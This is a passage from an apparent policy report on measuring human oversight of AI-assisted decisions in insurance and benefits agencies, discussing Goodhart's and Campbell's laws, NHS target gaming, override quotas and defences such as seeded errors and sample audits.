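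The number of people per thousand reserved decisions is therefore a useful early sign, and organisations already have the data. Evaluators should also ask whether those people have ever refused as a group, and what happened when they did. Pay is harder to interpret because it also depends on general demand for the profession.

### Counting the cost of a limit

Limits on delegation to AI can make decisions slower, more expensive or less accurate. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84% of large insurers in a 2024 survey used AI for some operational purposes, in the hope of reducing errors and freeing reviewers for complex cases. Patients could benefit because, as Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* explains, insurers' advance approval of treatment is costly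 and delays care. Employers object that the rules are unclear. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) quotes the business group CalChamber's complaint about "undefined standards" in SB 947.

How much clinician time a limit requires depends heavily on which decisions it reserves for clinicians. SB 1120's ban on software covers denials, delays and modifications, and appears to allow automatic approvals. Suppose a plan receives 10,000 requests a month, and software would approve 8,000 and deny 2,000. At ten minutes each, clinicians would need about 333 hours a month to review the proposed denials. Reviewing all 10,000 requests would take about 1,667 hours and require roughly eight more full-time clinicians, mostly to confirm approvals.

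Evaluators need the same detail on accuracy. If the clinicians reverse 200 of the 2,000 proposed denials, and 150 of those reversals are right, the limit prevents 150 wrong denials and adds 50 wrong approvals. The two kinds of error affect different people, so reporting only the net figure of 100 would hide a trade-off that the legislature should decide. If review also delays all 2,000 answers by a day, patients together wait about 13 extra days for each wrong denial prevented. An evaluator can report this delay without judging whether preventing the wrong denials justifies it.

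She should compare the limit with what the organisation would otherwise do, not with perfect software, and include cheaper ways to achieve the same gain. By January 2028 at the latest, another Californian law, SB 306, will end advance approval for many services that plans approve at least 90% of the time. That removes the wait without handing the decision to software. It will also change the mix of requests that clinicians see, so denial rates from before and after the change won't be comparable.

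Evaluators should count human influence separately when weighing a limit's costs and benefits, because one year's error rate can't capture the value of being able to change course later. They shouldn't assume that an expensive limit is working, but they should be suspicious of a very cheap one. If clinicians spent 1.2 seconds on each of the 2,000 proposed denials, they would finish in forty minutes, and the limit would cost the plan almost nothing because they would hardly be making any decisions.

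## When the indicator replaces the goal

Testing the review duty gives the benefits agency figures it did not have before, such as how often caseworkers override the software and how long they spend on each file. If managers or regulators start to judge offices by these figures, staff can improve them without gaining more say over decisions. This is goal displacement, which means pursuing an indicator or procedure instead of the purpose it was meant to serve.

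### Merton, Campbell and Goodhart

The classic account is an essay on bureaucracy that the sociologist Robert Merton published in 1940 and reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). An organisation needs its officials to behave reliably, so it trains them to follow rules strictly. This makes the organisation efficient in general, but the officials come to value the rules for their own sake and fail to adapt to cases their rules do not cover. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because his time on Byrd's expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, although the expedition was American and its ship flew the American flag.

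This can happen without cheating, or even measurement. Merton thought officials clung to rules partly because their careers rewarded conformity and partly out of pride in their craft. A caseworker displaces the goal in this way if she completes every box on the review form but ignores a payslip that would prove the claim, because it arrived a day after the deadline.

Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is the principle that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. For example, American police departments have come under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. Some burglars got lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which they may not have committed, so the pressure corrupted both the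 clearance rate and the sentencing.

Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's writing on British monetary policy. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts that in 1970 Goodhart and a colleague found a fairly stable relationship between the money supply and later changes in output and prices. Britain's experience of using such relationships to manage the economy led him to conclude that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The law is about a relationship between two quantities, which can break even if everyone is honest.

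All three processes could affect the review duty. An evaluator would look for Merton's by watching how caseworkers handle unusual files, and for Campbell's by comparing reported figures with an independent count. She would look for Goodhart's by checking whether offices with more overrides still let fewer errors through after the regulator set a target for overrides.

### Four ways a measure fails

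*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In each, a regulator has a goal, *G*, but can act only on a metric, *M*.

- **Regressional.** The metric equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest *M* also selects for luck. Suppose 32 offices each catch half of all errors, and the evaluator seeds 20 errors in each. By chance alone, the best office will probably catch 14 or 15, and a regulator who copies its methods will gain nothing.
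- **Extremal.** The metric tracks the goal in the usual range but not beyond it, like a wind gauge that reads too low in a storm. Raising review time from four minutes to twenty may help caseworkers notice errors. Raising it from sixty to ninety probably won't.
- **Causal.** The regulator changes the metric without affecting the goal, like a teacher who raises pupils' grades by rewriting them. If the agency locks the "approve" button for ten minutes, every review takes longer but nobody has to read the file.
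- **Adversarial.** People with their own aims exploit the metric. In a story from colonial India, British officials paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. An agency paid for each error its caseworkers corrected would similarly gain by leaving known faults in the software.

Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in the adversarial category and regard the regressional effect as unavoidable because no practical metric is exact. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of the scheme, argues that Goodhart's original law does not seem to have been about regressional effects, and that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful.

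Both objections are fair. An office that tops a league table by luck does not show that control has broken anything. The adversarial group also combines a caseworker who rejects files at random, which changes what happens to claimants, with a manager who edits the log afterwards, which changes only the record. But the scheme is useful for choosing a remedy, because more data reduces noise and does not help against people who are producing the data to please the regulator.

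Pushing a metric higher may stop helping or even do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies these outcomes with the model *M* = *G* + error, where *M* is the metric and *G* is the goal. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large values of the goal, *M* and *G* are negatively correlated among the highest values of *M*, so pushing the metric further makes things worse.

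Override rates can behave similarly. If 8% of recommended refusals are wrong, an office can correct at most that 8%, but it can override any share. If it overrides 40%, at least four-fifths of its overrides are mistakes.

### Targets in the English health service

England's National Health Service (NHS) is a well-documented case. From 2001 the government published an annual rating of zero to three stars for each trust, a local NHS organisation that runs services such as hospitals or ambulances. The fifth and last set of ratings appeared in July 2005, according to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006). A few key targets, mostly for waiting times, counted heavily, and managers of trusts that missed them risked public shaming and dismissal.

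*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes large improvements in reported performance. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments. By spring 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using them. Ambulance trusts had been expected since 1996 to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After the target began to count towards star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst trust reached nearly 70% within a year.

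Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland offer a rough comparison group, because their health services had no star ratings and did not link performance to direct penalties or rewards. In March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than twelve months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Some of the improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In those trusts the number of responses spiked at eight minutes, while in the others it declined fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. Trusts also classed anywhere from fewer than 10% to more than 50% of emergency calls as life-threatening, so two trusts with the same score could have been timing very different calls.

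Hospitals found several ways to meet the targets for emergency departments. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when the government measured waiting times. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they could be sure of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed those ambulances' next calls. Another target required hospitals to give emergency patients a bed within twelve hours of deciding to admit them, and some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

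The worst documented harm came from neglecting follow-up care, which no target covered. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Staff reports linked this to 25 patients losing their vision over two years, which is probably an underestimate.

Independent surveys suggest the gains were partly real. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had waited less than that. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the survey figure 77%. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data and much of it came from the trusts being rated.

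The government had little reason to look for manipulation. *goodharts law* (2018), a repost of what seems to be Goodhart's own later account, points out that authorities that set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation so that they can claim success. An evaluator of the review duty should therefore not assume that the regulator will want to check the agency's figures.

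### A quota for overrides

Suppose a regulator reads that reviewers who never override software are not reviewing it, and requires the benefits agency to override 5% of recommended refusals. With the old software, the agency handles 10,000 recommended refusals a year, of which 800 are wrong, and caseworkers correct 156 of those. To reach 500 overrides, they need 344 more. They have no more time to read files than before, so they choose these at random from the 9,844 refusals they would have let stand.

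Of those 9,844 refusals, 644 (about 6.5%) are wrong, so on average the random overrides correct about 22.5 errors and reverse about 321.5 correct refusals.

| | Before the quota | After the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 156 | 500 |
| Override rate | 1.6% | 5% |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 156 | about 178 |
| Sound refusals reversed | 0 | about 321 |
| Wrong refusals left standing | 644 | about 622 |
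| Share of overrides that were right | 100% | about 36% |

The override rate has more than tripled, but corrections have risen by only about a seventh. These figures assume that the first 156 overrides were all correct. If caseworkers had also been wrongly overriding 1% of the 9,200 sound refusals, the override rate would have started at 2.5% and they would have needed only 252 more overrides. They would have ended with about 173 corrections and 327 reversals of sound refusals, so the conclusion hardly depends on the assumption.

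Human influence has fallen. Suppose caseworkers prevailed in 25% of their disagreements with the software before the quota. Now about 3.5% of the refusals that would have stood are reversed at random, including some the caseworker agrees with. By the formula used earlier, the chance of refusal is 0.965 if the caseworker favours refusal and 0.75 × 0.965 = 0.724 if she favours granting the claim. The difference is 0.241, down from 0.25. The drop is small, but random overrides cannot add influence because they do not depend on anyone's judgement.

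The quota would also be a poor guide for honest offices. With the old software, perfect caseworkers would override 8% of recommendations, so a very good office could let its work slip and still pass. If the vendor cut the error rate to 3%, perfect caseworkers would override 3% and fail. The regulator can set the right quota only if it knows how many recommendations are wrong, and if it knew that, it could measure corrections directly.

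Quotas based on past results create another problem, which economists call the ratchet effect. Soviet planners tended to raise a factory's target after a good year, so sensible managers avoided exceeding it by much. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". An office that overrode 8% this year might worry that the regulator would demand 8% next year, even if the vendor had fixed the software by then.

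Honest managers may also start to game the indicator. Bevan and Hood distinguish "honest triers", who share the regulator's aims and report truthfully, from "reactive gamers", who share the aims but manipulate the system when they have reason and opportunity. An office that truthfully reports 1.6% looks negligent beside a neighbour that reports 5%, and after a year or two its manager may copy the neighbour.

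### Other indicators that can mislead

For each kind of rule, the table lists indicators that a busy regulator might well adopt because they are easy to collect. It also gives a way each indicator could improve while people lose influence.

| Indicator | Kind of rule | How it can improve while influence falls | Check that would reveal this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Oversight duty | Caseworkers reject refusals at random | Independent reassessment of overridden files |
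| Review minutes | Oversight duty | Files stay open while caseworkers do other work | Seeded errors |
| Training certificates | Oversight duty | Courses take time away from reading files | Catch rates before and after the course |
| Reports published | Disclosure rule | Officials receive more reports than they can read | Flaws planted in mock reports |
| Share of decisions signed by people | Delegation limit | The same staff sign more decisions, faster | Time per decision and reassessment of a sample |

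Training takes time away from examining files. Caseworkers in the benefits agency spend 1,800 hours a year on that work. If a compulsory course takes up 180 of those hours, they examine a tenth fewer files and have to notice about 56% of errors instead of 50% to keep corrections at 156. A good course might achieve that. A twenty-minute video with a quiz that everyone passes would also produce certificates, but it probably wouldn't improve detection that much.

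A count of published reports rewards volume. Merton repeats an account of officials who resisted a new elected superior by bringing him so many documents that he could not sign them all, let alone read them. An AI developer could similarly overwhelm a small state office by filing hundreds of pages for every minor update, and its higher count would look like greater openness. Publication can also be selective, as it may have been under New York's hiring law.

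The share of decisions that people sign can rise because they spend less time on each one. The health plan described earlier had clinicians spend ten minutes on each of 2,000 proposed denials a month. If a regulator asked what share of all 10,000 decisions a clinician had signed, the plan could tell the same clinicians to sign everything. The share would rise from 20% to 100%, and the time for each denial would fall from ten minutes to two.

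Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that some distortion is unavoidable, and that specifying metrics closer to the true goal is part of the remedy. For the review duty, influence in disagreements is much closer to the goal than the override rate, but caseworkers can manipulate it too if their pay depends on it. In the earlier example, reviewers prevailed in 30 of 120 disagreements, or 25%. If they had recorded agreement in 60 of the cases where they expected to give way, the figure would have doubled to 50% (30 of 60) without changing any decision.

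### Pressure from the evaluation itself

Evaluators contribute to the problem by choosing what to count. Caseworkers who learn that a test is under way may tell each other what the seeded errors look like. Suppose they catch 30% of ordinary errors but can recognise half of the seeded ones as fakes, because the invented payslips all use the same typeface. They then catch all of the fakes they recognise and 30% of the rest, or 65% of the seeded errors (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 30%). The evaluator would report a catch rate more than twice the real one.

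This could also bias a trial. In the plan for 32 offices, half start the full duty a year early. If managers of those offices believe their careers depend on the result, they have more reason than the others to coach their staff, and the difference between the groups will include the effect of the coaching. The evaluator should therefore give both groups the same test, on the same terms.

Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, recommended a moratorium on evaluating particular administrators, but not on evaluating alternative policies. He predicted that administrators who felt threatened would sabotage the measurement, citing anecdotes about officials who tried to suppress unwelcome findings. His advice is easy to follow for the review duty because comparing sixteen early offices with sixteen late ones requires only group results. The evaluator can therefore promise not to give the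 agency figures for any single office, but managers then cannot use the trial to find out which offices need help.

The standards that an evaluator sets in advance can also become targets. If offices know that noticing four-fifths of seeded errors counts as success, an office that notices 90% can relax and still succeed. The evaluator could leave the standard with an independent body until the results are in, so that neither she nor the offices can adjust to it.

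### Defences and their costs

Collecting more indicators does not by itself prevent gaming. The star ratings drew on about fifty kinds of target, yet a trust with three stars could contain a scandalously poor clinical service. Researchers also found no relationship between stars and the quality of adult critical care. Bevan and Hood cite an economic model in which neither a few good measures nor many poor ones prevent serious distortion if they leave out important parts of the work.

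A better approach is to choose indicators that the same trick would move in opposite directions. Random overrides raise the override rate from 1.6% to 5% but cut the share of overrides that are right from 100% to 36%. An office could still do well on both by overriding only glaring mistakes, so the evaluator also needs to plant errors and measure the share that the office catches. Collecting all three indicators takes more work, and somebody has to decide what to do when they conflict.

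**Unannounced seeded errors** are hard to prepare for. Bevan and Hood recommend telling people how monitoring works but not exactly when or where it will happen. Drivers, for example, may know where speed cameras are but not whether they are switched on. To show the danger of a fully public test, they use the case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients. A statistical check of past death records would have identified him by 1988. But they think that if he had known about such a check, he would probably have kept the number of deaths low enough to pass.

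Caseworkers would need up to 213 hours to examine twenty seeded errors in each of 32 offices, at twenty minutes per file. Secrecy may also damage trust, so the agency should tell staff that it runs such tests throughout the year and will not punish individuals for missing an error. Bevan and Hood base their proposal on their reading of health targets and Soviet planning. They call it plausible but did not test it, and they were not writing about AI.

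Keeping measures separate from rewards removes the motive for cheating, but the British evidence shows that an accurate measure without consequences may change nothing. Ambulance trusts largely ignored the eight-minute target for years before it affected their ratings, and reported waiting times in the rest of the United Kingdom, where there were no sanctions, mostly did not improve. The agency could use seeded errors only for learning, while the regulator enforces requirements that are harder to fake, such as that the reviewers exist and that their overrides take effect.

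**Audits of samples** have the most direct evidence behind them. In 2002, auditors spot-checked waiting-list figures at 41 English trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. An earlier investigation had found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Five of those cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders. These results show that audits can detect false figures, but not how much the threat of an audit deters people from producing them.

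An independent caseworker could audit the override quota by reassessing 100 of the 500 overrides, which would take only about 33 hours. If 36 turned out to be right, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, which is precise enough to show that most of the 500 were mistakes. The auditor must not report to anyone who benefits from good figures. She should also visit offices in person, since inspectors of nursing homes in the United States and Australia rarely leave without a useful tip from a member of staff.

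**Rotation** means changing what the evaluator checks. Each quarter she could draw lots to decide which of the five links in the agency's chain to test, so that managers have a reason to look after all of them. But she would then test each link only once every fifteen months on average, and might be late to discover that one had failed. Changing the auditors as well would make it harder for them to become too friendly with an office, but the new auditors would know less about it. The case for rotation is an inference from the value of unpredictability, and rotation itself still needs a trial.

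**A rule for retiring an indicator** sets out in advance when to stop using it. For the override rate, the regulator might drop the quota if an audit finds that fewer than half of all overrides were right. The 36% in the example would trigger this rule. The condition should be based on whether the indicator still tracks the goal, because a regulator that can drop an indicator whenever its level is embarrassing will be tempted to do so.

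Retiring an indicator breaks the record that evaluators use to follow change over time, and its replacement may be worse. When the government decided to abolish the star ratings, Bevan and Hood found that the new arrangements relied more on self-assessment and readily available data than on site visits, and expected gaming to become harder to discover. The regulator should therefore have the replacement audited before relying on it. The evaluator can also keep collecting the old indicator without attaching consequences to it, in case it becomes informative again once nobody has a reason to manipulate it.
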